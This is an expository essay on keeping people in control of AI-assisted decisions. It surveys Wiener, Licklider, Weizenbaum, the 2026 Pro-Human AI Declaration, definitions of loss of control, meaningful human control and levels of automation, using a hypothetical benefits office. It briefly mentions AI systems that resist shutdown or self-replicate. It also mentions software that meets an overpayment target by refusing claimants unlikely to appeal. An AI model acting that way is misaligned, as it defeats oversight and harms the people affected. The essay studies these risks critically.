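# Keeping People in Control of Decisions, with Computers in a Supporting Role

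## The goal and where it came from

The goal is for people to keep control of important decisions, with computers only supporting them. Computers can inform, draft and carry out decisions, but a person who could really have chosen otherwise should make them. Versions of this goal appear in data protection statutes, international principles on artificial intelligence, trade union statements and the writing of computer scientists since the middle of the twentieth century.

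Either claim can be true without the other, as an imagined benefits office shows. The office pays support to people who are too ill to work. An AI system processes each application along with its medical letters and payroll records, estimates how likely it is that the applicant qualifies, and drafts a letter granting or refusing the money. A caseworker signs the letter. Suppose she has three minutes for each file and signs whatever the system drafts. The computer officially has a supporting role, but the people in the office decide very little. Suppose instead that the managers let the system grant straightforward applications by itself, but they check the results every month and could return to the old procedure next week if they disliked what they found. The computer then has more than a supporting role in those applications, but people keep a good deal of control.

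### Decisions, delegation and oversight

Writers on this subject use the word "decision" in different ways. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a decision is the output of an algorithm, so a spam filter makes decisions, and the benefits system has decided a claim as soon as it produces a score. Bergstra (2011), in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, starts instead from the act of deciding, which may result in a plan, a command or a yes or no that other people see and then put into effect. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) adds that the decider needs a suitable role for the result to carry weight with those people. On this account, software can pick from a set of alternatives, but picking is less than deciding, and it is hard to imagine software in a role with authority unless it impersonates a person who has one.

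The second usage fits the benefits office better, because a letter with the office's authority behind it settles the claim, and a score of 0.31 alone changes nothing for the claimant. But an office can give software its authority more easily than the 2012 paper suggests, just by letting the letters go out unread.

Delegation means handing a decision to another person or to a machine, with or without the power to take it back. Ministers delegate to agencies and agencies to caseworkers, so delegating does not by itself mean losing control. People start to lose control when taking the decision back is no longer practical. For example, an office that has dismissed its caseworkers still has the right to assess claims by hand but has no one to do it.

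Human oversight means watching a system's operation or outputs, with authority to correct, override or stop it. A person is "in the loop" when they must act before an output takes effect. For example, a caseworker who must sign each letter before it goes out is in the loop. If the letters went out automatically and a supervisor checked a sample of fifty a week, with power to reverse any of them or halt the system, the supervisor would have oversight without being in the loop.

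Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone thinks about the claim. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* repeats a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared, because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. Some may also follow the computer to reduce their responsibility. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

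### Wiener, Licklider and Weizenbaum

Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener was designing an antiaircraft cannon during the Second World War when he and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Soon after the war, Wiener began to write and lecture about the social consequences of cybernetics. At first, much of his concern was with work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted that demand for purely repetitive factory labor would end abruptly, and he thought some "machinery of judgment" was conceivable even on large farms.

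In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that people can always intervene in a machine's operation because people made it. His counterexample was a program for playing checkers. It adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, to fit the games already won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

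Wiener's main argument, though, is about time and information. A machine may work so fast that its owners understand what it did only after the damage is complete. The power to stop it doesn't help unless somebody knows when to stop it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles may be healthy but the patient cannot stand because they send back no sense of the body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. He concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt in time had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

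The same applies to the benefits office. If managers set the system to reduce overpayments, it might do so by refusing claims from sick people who are unlikely to appeal. The managers could turn the system off at any time, but every monthly report would make it look successful.

Wiener also saw a problem with the supporting role. He noted that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His evidence is thin, since he only supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. Still, the two halves of the goal are in real tension, because a more capable assistant is more useful but its user is less able to tell when its advice is wrong.

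Two months earlier, Licklider (1960) had taken a more hopeful view in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines do the routine work that prepares for a decision. His evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. In one case he spent several hours calculating to make six experiments comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but he also noticed that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical labor they would take. This matters for control because a machine that did the labor would have left him freer to choose. Similarly, a system that assembles the file and checks the arithmetic could give a caseworker more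 time for the doubtful claims.

Licklider knew how such a partnership could go wrong. In some large information and control systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and they were there "more to help than to be helped". He also treated the partnership as temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The period before then might last 10, 15 or 500 years. Licklider divided the work according to whether people or machines do each part better, so under his argument people have no reason to keep any of it once machines do every part better.

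Joseph Weizenbaum wanted a limit that would not move with the technology. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had written ELIZA, a chatbot that could parody a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions, and he was startled by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. In Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is computation, something that a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing comes from judgment, which also takes in things outside mathematics, such as emotions. (The 2012 paper on decision taking uses the words the other way round: its machines choose and its people decide.)

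Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but he objected to letting them. In the central passage, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he writes, "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks." His first reason is that even their correct answers would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His second is that nobody yet has a way of making computers wise. The passage does not separate the two reasons, though only the first would still apply if someone built a wise computer.

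He also had a worry that does not depend on a theory of wisdom. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes him warning in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, so nobody has a basis for challenging it. A claimant whose claim is refused, for example, needs a person who can explain the refusal and change it.

Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, admired Weizenbaum's book but objected that it never explains what judgment is, which leaves readers with "an empty faith in an undefined other". This objection seems right, and it matters in practice because without some account of judgment, nobody can tell whether the caseworker with three minutes per file is exercising any. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), reports a political objection from the novelist Stanisław Lem. Lem held that the danger lay in global structures of power, not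 in the technology, and that moral appeals to scientists distracted from that danger. Sarasin adds that Weizenbaum ignores how much dull routine work computers spare people, a complaint Licklider might have made.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The idea still entered law and policy. France legislated on automated decisions in 1978. *Maintaining Control Over AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that by 2021 more than 50 countries had endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or the G20's parallel guidelines. Both make "human-centric" AI a core goal.

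Machines have become more capable since then. In late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. As machines improve, Licklider's reason for leaving decisions with people weakens, so anyone who still wants people to decide needs a different reason.

The fullest current statement of the goal is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised the project. Its chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the work, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. According to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote the text in several workshops and met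 in New Orleans to ratify it. Governments have also begun to write their own statements, including Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact".

The unusual mix of signatories includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft. By early December 2026 the website showed totals of 908 people and 313 organizations. The second figure is only a rough guide, since the published list repeats some names and includes very small businesses alongside national unions. But it does include groups that seldom sign the same statements, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

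The text has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, the dangers of concentrated power, the protection of childhood, family and community, personal liberty and agency, and the accountability of AI companies. The theme of control, headed "Keeping Humans in Charge", holds seven of them. Four apply broadly:

- Humanity must remain in control, and humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".
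- Humans should have the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems.
- Powerful systems must have an off switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly.
- Companies must describe their systems' capabilities and limits honestly.

The other three concern the most advanced systems. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. They oppose designing systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, they want it reviewed before development by an independent body with the authority to forbid it.

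The first principle permits delegation. A legislature that voted to let software settle every benefits claim could satisfy it, so long as people kept the authority and capacity that the second principle requires. Weizenbaum would have opposed this delegation if the claims called for wisdom. Capacity is harder to secure than authority, because the hurried caseworker has all the authority she needs but cannot use it. In the Declaration, the claim that computers should only support people is weaker than the claim that people should be in control. It comes mostly from the preamble, which rejects a "race to replace" people in jobs and decision-making roles and prefers tools that amplify human potential.

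The seven principles also do not settle which people should be in charge. They refer variously to "humanity", "humans" and "human operators". Another theme requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attached its own statement that workers must have a say in when and how technology is developed and deployed, and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. In the benefits office, the caseworkers, the claimants, the agency's director and the voters could each claim that they should decide.

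The institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, taken online on February 19 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents chose between two statements. In Statement A, as the institute summarises it, AI serves people instead of replacing them, and humans remain in charge. It also includes limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and companies that answer for the harm they cause. In Statement B, AI develops quickly under light rules, engineers provide most of the safety through good design and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% chose A, 10% chose B and 10% were unsure. Statement A was the choice of 89% of those who had backed Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who had backed Trump.

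The Declaration's website presents this as a choice of "human control over speed by 8 to 1". That overstates the result, because someone who cared only about protecting children, or only about privacy, had good reason to pick Statement A. A narrower question in the same survey is better evidence. Respondents chose between keeping AI under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems, and giving AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. Human control still won by a very large margin, 77% to 11%. But the sponsor was campaigning for that answer, with an advertising budget of up to $8 million, and neither question included the possibility that human control might reduce accuracy.

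In a separate poll from the same spring, Quinnipiac University (2026) did mention accuracy. It asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if the AI tool were proven more accurate than a person. Three percent chose the AI alone, 14 percent chose a human alone, and 81 percent wanted both. The question did not specify whose reading should count when the two disagree.

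## What it means for people to be in control

Most people in these surveys wanted humans to stay in control of AI, but the pollsters did not say what would count as control. The research literature is often no clearer. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that many writers who warn about losing control of AI never define what that means, so readers have to guess what people would lose.

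They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Travelling faster than light is not plausibly attainable, and nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does.

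Under this definition, power over things matters only as a means to an end. An off switch for the benefits software, for example, does not by itself get money to people who are too ill to work. People can also delegate a great deal and remain in control, as a shepherd with a good dog can bring the flock home without directing each sheep.

Chin and colleagues call the means of achieving a goal a system. A system can include people and rules as well as machines, so the office's system includes its caseworkers, forms and appeals procedure. Chin and colleagues express control as a function f(g, s), which is "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s has a high chance of achieving it. An agency is in control of a goal g if it has some system s for which f(g, s) = yes. It can therefore be in control of answering claims within a month without being in control of paying the right people. An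 agency is in control in general if it only takes on goals and systems for which the function is "yes".

People can be in control in the general sense just by wanting less. One of the paper's examples of resetting a goal is a job applicant who gives up and claims unemployment benefits instead. He still sets and achieves goals, but few people would say he kept control of his working life. Asking about the goal he gave up gives a more sensible answer, so it is usually better to ask whether someone is in control of a named goal.

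### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues argue that people need four things to be in control: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and sub-goals within their system that serve the main goal.

People have to keep setting goals because circumstances change. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can change the route, book a later flight or call off the trip, but one who insists on the original route may lose the whole holiday. In the benefits office, a legislature sets the broad aim, the agency turns it into targets, and managers choose the score above which the software grants a claim. Suppose the legislature then extends support to people with chronic fatigue, but the agency has spent its budget on software that cannot assess fatigue and would cost too much to replace. The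 agency can still achieve its old goal but cannot take on the new one, so it has lost some control even though the software still works as it did when the agency bought it.

The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening comes from cybernetics, and Wiener's bankrupt bottle manufacturer is an example of failed sensing. Sensing can also be biased. A bus company that plans its routes from its app's data will overlook older passengers who don't use the app. The benefits office's monthly reports may also leave out sick people who gave up after a refusal. Even with good information, managers can decide badly if they misjudge how people will react to a new rule. The office can also decide correctly but act too late, for example by reversing a refusal after the claimant has lost her home.

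The requirement of capacity is a version of the "law of requisite variety", which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. A system needs a timely response for each kind of disturbance it will meet. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and even a powerful one is useless if its thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues also separate what a system could do from what it will actually do. Only the responses it will actually make count toward control. If the owner of a powerful heater has capped its output to save fuel, the room still gets cold. Similarly, the caseworker with three minutes per file could telephone the claimant's doctor or refuse to sign, but at that pace she will do neither.

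Finally, sub-goals must fit the main goal. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a driver may scan the code and keep the parcel. A benefits team with a target for closing files can meet it by refusing every application with a missing page. In the Netherlands, between 2013 and 2019, the authorities used AI to flag "high-risk" applicants for childcare benefits, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Chin and colleagues interpret this as a case of a misaligned sub-goal. They presume that the software picked out features related to nationality and patterns of income, when its intended goal was to find fraud. But people also had to act on the flags, so the software's goal can only be part of the explanation.

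These requirements overlap, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. If the agency gives caseworkers stricter rules, their decisions will follow its policy more closely, but they will have less room to deal with a claim that the agency did not foresee. A single failure can also involve two of the requirements. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, which is a lack of capacity. But managers had launched in that cold under pressure to keep to a schedule, which is a conflict between launching quickly and launching safely. The four requirements therefore work better as a checklist than as a way to find the single cause of a failure.

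### Control by whom, and of what

Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If one of the delivery company's drivers steals the truck and everything in it, he is in control, because he has set a goal and achieved it, but the company is not. Similarly, we can't answer "Are people in control of benefits decisions?" without specifying which people and which decisions. For example, the director may reliably meet her budget in a way that leaves claimants unable to plan next month's rent.

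The level matters because people can lose control of small things and keep control of large ones. After the Titanic hit the iceberg, some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America alive. When the benefits software grants straightforward claims by itself, nobody controls the individual grants, but the managers may still control the scheme if their monthly checks would find a serious error. Sometimes people have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. For example, an employer who wants experts to solve a hard problem cannot dictate every step.

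People can also lose control without AI gaining it. Suppose claimants begin to write their appeals with chatbots, and the office's monthly total rises from 200 short letters to 2,000 long ones. Each is plausible and has a legal deadline. The office will either miss deadlines or stop reading the letters properly, even though no AI system has taken charge and every chatbot has done what its user asked. Courts already face a version of this problem, because fake evidence is easy to generate but hard to check.

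An organisation can also give its capacity away. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. Its service then got worse in unusual cases, and its chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began to hire again. Klarna's loss of capacity was temporary, but recovery could be harder if many organisations failed together. In 2025 three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one of them could stop work in thousands of offices at once.

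The drawback of defining control this broadly is that "loss of control" no longer implies a catastrophe, or even anything to do with AI, since a blizzard or a strike can also stop people from achieving their goals. Chin and colleagues accept this, and add that losing control does not always cause harm. The broad definition still seems useful for a benefits office, where ordinary failures are far more likely than a machine takeover, but readers learn very little from a claim of "loss of control" until its author names the people and the goal.

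Two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, object more radically that control of social systems is a fantasy. They hold that outsiders can only disturb such a system, which then responds according to its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that, in their sense of the word, people are in control if they observe a system and shape its conditions so that the desired results reliably follow. The disagreement is mostly about the word "control". For example, a director does not dictate her caseworkers' every action, but she does set their hours, training and targets.

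### From guidance control to meaningful human control

An office could meet all four requirements even if nobody there understood how its software selects claims or would answer for a mistake. People who ask for "meaningful" human control want more than reliable results. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36's principle was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and thus be morally responsible for them.

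The principle won wide support before anyone had explained it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to explain it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the free will debate, in which philosophers had long argued about what kind of control makes a person responsible. Some believe that responsibility requires a special human power to escape ordinary causes. If so, handing any decision to a machine might end responsibility for it. Others, called compatibilists, think people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, so a person might still be responsible when acting through a machine.

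Two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions. The first is that the process leading to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a good range of circumstances, a person acting through that process would recognise strong reasons to act differently and would act on them. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go outside and help someone, but cannot make himself do it, fails this condition. The second is that the process must be the person's own. She must accept that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. A brainwashed person fails this condition, but someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin toss her own method and cannot shift the blame to the coin.

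Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then count machines as part of the process by which people decide. In the benefits office, the process that has to respond to reasons includes the caseworker, her screen and the software behind it. This extension is natural for responsiveness but less so for ownership, because the caseworker, unlike the person with the coin, did not choose the tool she uses. Their version of ownership therefore allows the responsible person to be someone else, such as a designer or a manager.

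### Tracking, and the husky in the snow

To make responsiveness more exact, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Suppose a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While he is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. He returns, mistakes the replay for the live match, sees Federer about to win, and switches off. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer had good reason for his belief that Federer is champion, and it is true, but he does not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick says that a belief "tracks" the facts if it would change with them.

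Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many models, devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effects. They call this the tracking condition. To meet it, a system must track both facts and reasons, so that it would register any morally relevant difference in the situation and would behave differently if the relevant people's reasons were different.

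They illustrate the condition with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. To track the right property, it would have to label a wolf as a wolf in many possible settings and not label a husky as a wolf in any of them. It fails because it would label a husky in snow as a wolf.

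The benefits software could fail in the same way. Perhaps most successful claims in its training data came with long letters from hospital specialists, so it learned to look for long letters. It might then agree with the office's past decisions 98% of the time and still refuse a woman who is just as ill but has a short note from a village doctor. Rewriting the same medical findings as a short note and seeing whether the score changes could reveal the problem, but checking the software's accuracy on old files would not. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" imply that somebody must actually run this kind of test.

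Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities, and say that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They also note that people can change the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, the office could send every claim involving several illnesses straight to a caseworker.

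### Tracing, and the pilot who had no time

A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but she is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Philosophers call this step back to an earlier choice "tracing". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases with several people and a machine. Their tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these tests:

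- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of their own role.

Modern aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that steer them sharply away from danger. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it, for instance if the other pilot is plainly overriding his. If two aircraft collide, tracing responsibility means looking further back than the last few seconds, when the pilot had no time to think. Before the flight, the pilot should have checked, or had someone check for him, that the cockpit would let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skipped the check, responsibility can trace to that. If he did everything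 he should but an engineer or inspector failed at their job, it may trace to them. The designers also have a duty to build the system so that pilots can make such checks without undue difficulty.

The same person should meet both tests. Suppose the engineers who wrote the benefits software know that it does badly on claims involving mental illness, but assume that caseworkers will catch the errors. The director knows that she will answer for the errors, but thinks the software is accurate. Nobody both knows about the weakness and expects to answer for it, so nobody is likely to step in before claimants suffer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders. They stress that although tracing can identify someone to blame, its main purpose is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm. Better training for the director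 could close this gap, but a new rule making her liable would not.

### A person in the loop is not enough

On this account, a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. The hurried caseworker illustrates one reason. Another is that a person may be able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. As Chin and colleagues recount, an AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. Even careful reading might not have helped, because someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it up for approval.

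A person may not need to be in the loop to have control, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control an outcome from a distance, through choices they made well beforehand. If they are right, managers who tested the benefits software properly and limited it to suitable claims could have meaningful control over letters that no employee reads. Some critics of autonomous weapons, however, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

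A system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ends. One example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway, because an unlawful attack will bring a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly culpable. A minister could also order software that refuses claimants who are unlikely to appeal, understand exactly how it works, and defend it in parliament. Meaningful human control would not make this policy just, but it would give claimants and voters a particular person to oppose.

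The reasons can also come from a designer or a legislator rather than the person at the screen, because tracking requires only that they are human reasons. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws even if its driver interprets them differently. If a caseworker thinks that a claimant deserves support but the statute excludes him, software that refuses the claim may be tracking the legislature's reasons correctly. The system is then under meaningful human control even though the caseworker has no control over it.

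### Whose reasons count

This flexibility invites the objection that the tracking condition leaves unclear what a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes a motivating reason, which is the reason for which someone acts, from a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers who tried to turn the condition into engineering requirements had required systems to follow people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. If the appeal of meaningful human control comes from theories that explain control in this way, it must concern normative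 reasons too.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, replies with the case of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Engineers could limit the reasons the car considers, so that it avoids pedestrians but does not judge destinations. Another answer, which keeps to normative reasons, is that a passenger's right to choose his destination is itself a fact that counts in favour of obeying him. On balance, Veluwenkamp seems right that the facts matter more than anyone's state of mind, but the facts have to include who is entitled to decide.

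His reading does make the case of the minister harder to explain. A claimant's illness is a reason to pay her, whatever the minister wants, so software that ignores it fails to track normative reasons and is not under meaningful human control. But the minister is still responsible for the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to respond to the relevant moral reasons, which is hard to reconcile with their wish to count a weapon that serves a commander's unlawful plan as under meaningful human control.

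Some people who use the framework think tracking shows who is responsible. If a car follows the driver's reasons, for example, the driver is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp also argues that this works only if particular reasons belong to particular people. Some do, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Others apply to anyone in the same circumstances, such as the reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are of this second kind. If they are right, the operator and the designer have the same reasons, so finding out which reasons a system tracks cannot show which of them is responsible.

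He sees three possible responses. Defenders of the framework could deny that all reasons are shared in this way, which would mean rejecting a major family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and look elsewhere for a justification. Or they could use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and use tracking only to ask whether the system responds to the right things. He prefers the third, which also resolves the minister's case. Her software fails the tracking condition, and she is to blame under the tracing condition.

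Even if everyone agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not settle the decision. Kozlovski gives the example of software that recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant when there are good reasons for choosing either. The two patients are not exactly equal, but neither is the better choice. A system that scores every reason will still rank one first, and the doctor may not notice that she had a real choice to make. The software could decline to recommend either patient in such cases, but if such cases are common, the software would be of little use.

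### Vague in law

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control is not part of existing international humanitarian law and has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous. Governments can therefore all support it while disagreeing about what it requires.

The tracking and tracing conditions only partly answer this. They show what needs to be debated but leave open which reasons are relevant, how reliably a system must respond to them, and how well a person must understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present this as deliberate, since a robot that cares for patients should respond to signs of distress more readily than one that works in a shop. That is reasonable for a philosophical theory, but an official who has to approve a system needs a threshold. The gap is easier to fill for benefits decisions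 than for combat, because a benefits statute already lists the facts that entitle someone to support, while no such list covers every situation soldiers may meet. A regulator could therefore require tests of whether benefits software responds to those facts and ignores the length of the doctor's letter.

### A responsible person or a convenient one

The last objection is that an organisation could satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian. The car had a safety driver, who was an obvious person to hold responsible. Kozlovski argues that arbitrarily designating the safety driver, or a software engineer, would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person must have the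 training and the mental and physical ability to do the job, and the system must make it technically feasible for them to act on their responsibility.

Kozlovski also discusses a hiring manager called Herbert, whom Baum and colleagues invented for a 2022 paper. Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited AI system recommended it. He has good grounds to trust the system, but it is biased against Black women and does not show its reasoning. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert, despite having the final say, is not responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses: he does not deserve blame, he cannot explain the decision, and the decision does not express his own values. An explanation of the system's reasoning would help, but might not be enough if Herbert had no time to read it or no power to act on it.

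The tracing condition, properly applied, excludes people who are merely convenient to blame. Its weak point is the phrase "in a position to understand", because an agency could give each caseworker a 200-page manual and claim that she now met that requirement. If nobody meets the condition when it is applied honestly, the system is not under meaningful human control, and blaming someone afterwards does not change that. In the benefits office, the caseworker with three minutes per file is convenient to blame because her signature is on the letter. The manager who set the three-minute limit is a better candidate for meeting the condition, provided that he also understands what the software gets wrong.

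## What makes a computer's role a supporting one

The caseworker's signature does not show whether the software supports her or has replaced her in all but name. Engineers have tried since the 1970s to describe the steps between those two arrangements, and their best-known attempt came from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person could operate a remote vehicle's arms and sensors with help from a computer. They set out ten levels of automation, which Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, give roughly as follows:

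1. The person does the job and leaves the computer only to carry out the result.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also recommends an option, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer selects an action and takes it if the person approves.
6. The computer announces what it will do, early enough for the person to stop it.
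7. The computer acts, then reports.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and decides what to report.
10. The computer decides whether to act at all and whether to tell anyone.

The hurried caseworker works at level 5 because no letter goes out without her approval. If the office sent the letters automatically and a supervisor checked a sample afterwards, the process would move to level 7, yet people might catch more errors. The level describes the official procedure, but not how much time people have, what they know or who is responsible for mistakes.

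Tsamados and colleagues illustrate what the scale misses with the American Patriot missile system, which has a history of firing on friendly aircraft. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that training standards were missing, procedures were unclear, and operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. Choosing a different level on the scale would not have fixed any of these problems. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

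In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The benefits office has automated almost all of the gathering and analysis, and the caseworker comes in only when a decision has to be selected. Rating each stage separately is more informative than giving a single number, because it shows how much the software has done before she sees anything. If the software fails to collect a letter from the hospital, the estimate and the draft may both be wrong, and she will have no reason to suspect it.

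### High automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that the four stages kept the main fault of the original scale. He thought both versions treat full automation as the goal and imply that people lose some control with every step towards it. This is a little unfair to the 2000 paper, which was meant to help designers choose how far to automate each stage. But he was right that a single scale from "human" to "computer" has no place for a machine that does more and also gives its user more control.

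Shneiderman's alternative has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A mousetrap is low on both. Playing the piano is high in control and low in automation, which suits pianists. An airbag is high in automation and low in control because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. For complex and unfamiliar tasks, Shneiderman wants designs that are high on both axes.

Shneiderman illustrates this with pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine could vary the dose using sensors on the patient's body, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger lets the patient ask for more, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In the design he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but software calculates a safe dose for that patient, and staff in a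 control centre watch hundreds of the devices for failures.

Automation and human control can both increase here because they apply to different things. The patient decides when to get relief, while the software sets the dose. Similarly, a phone camera sets the focus and aperture while the photographer chooses the picture. People give up control of the details and gain control of the result, like the employer Chin and colleagues describe, who lets experts choose their own methods.

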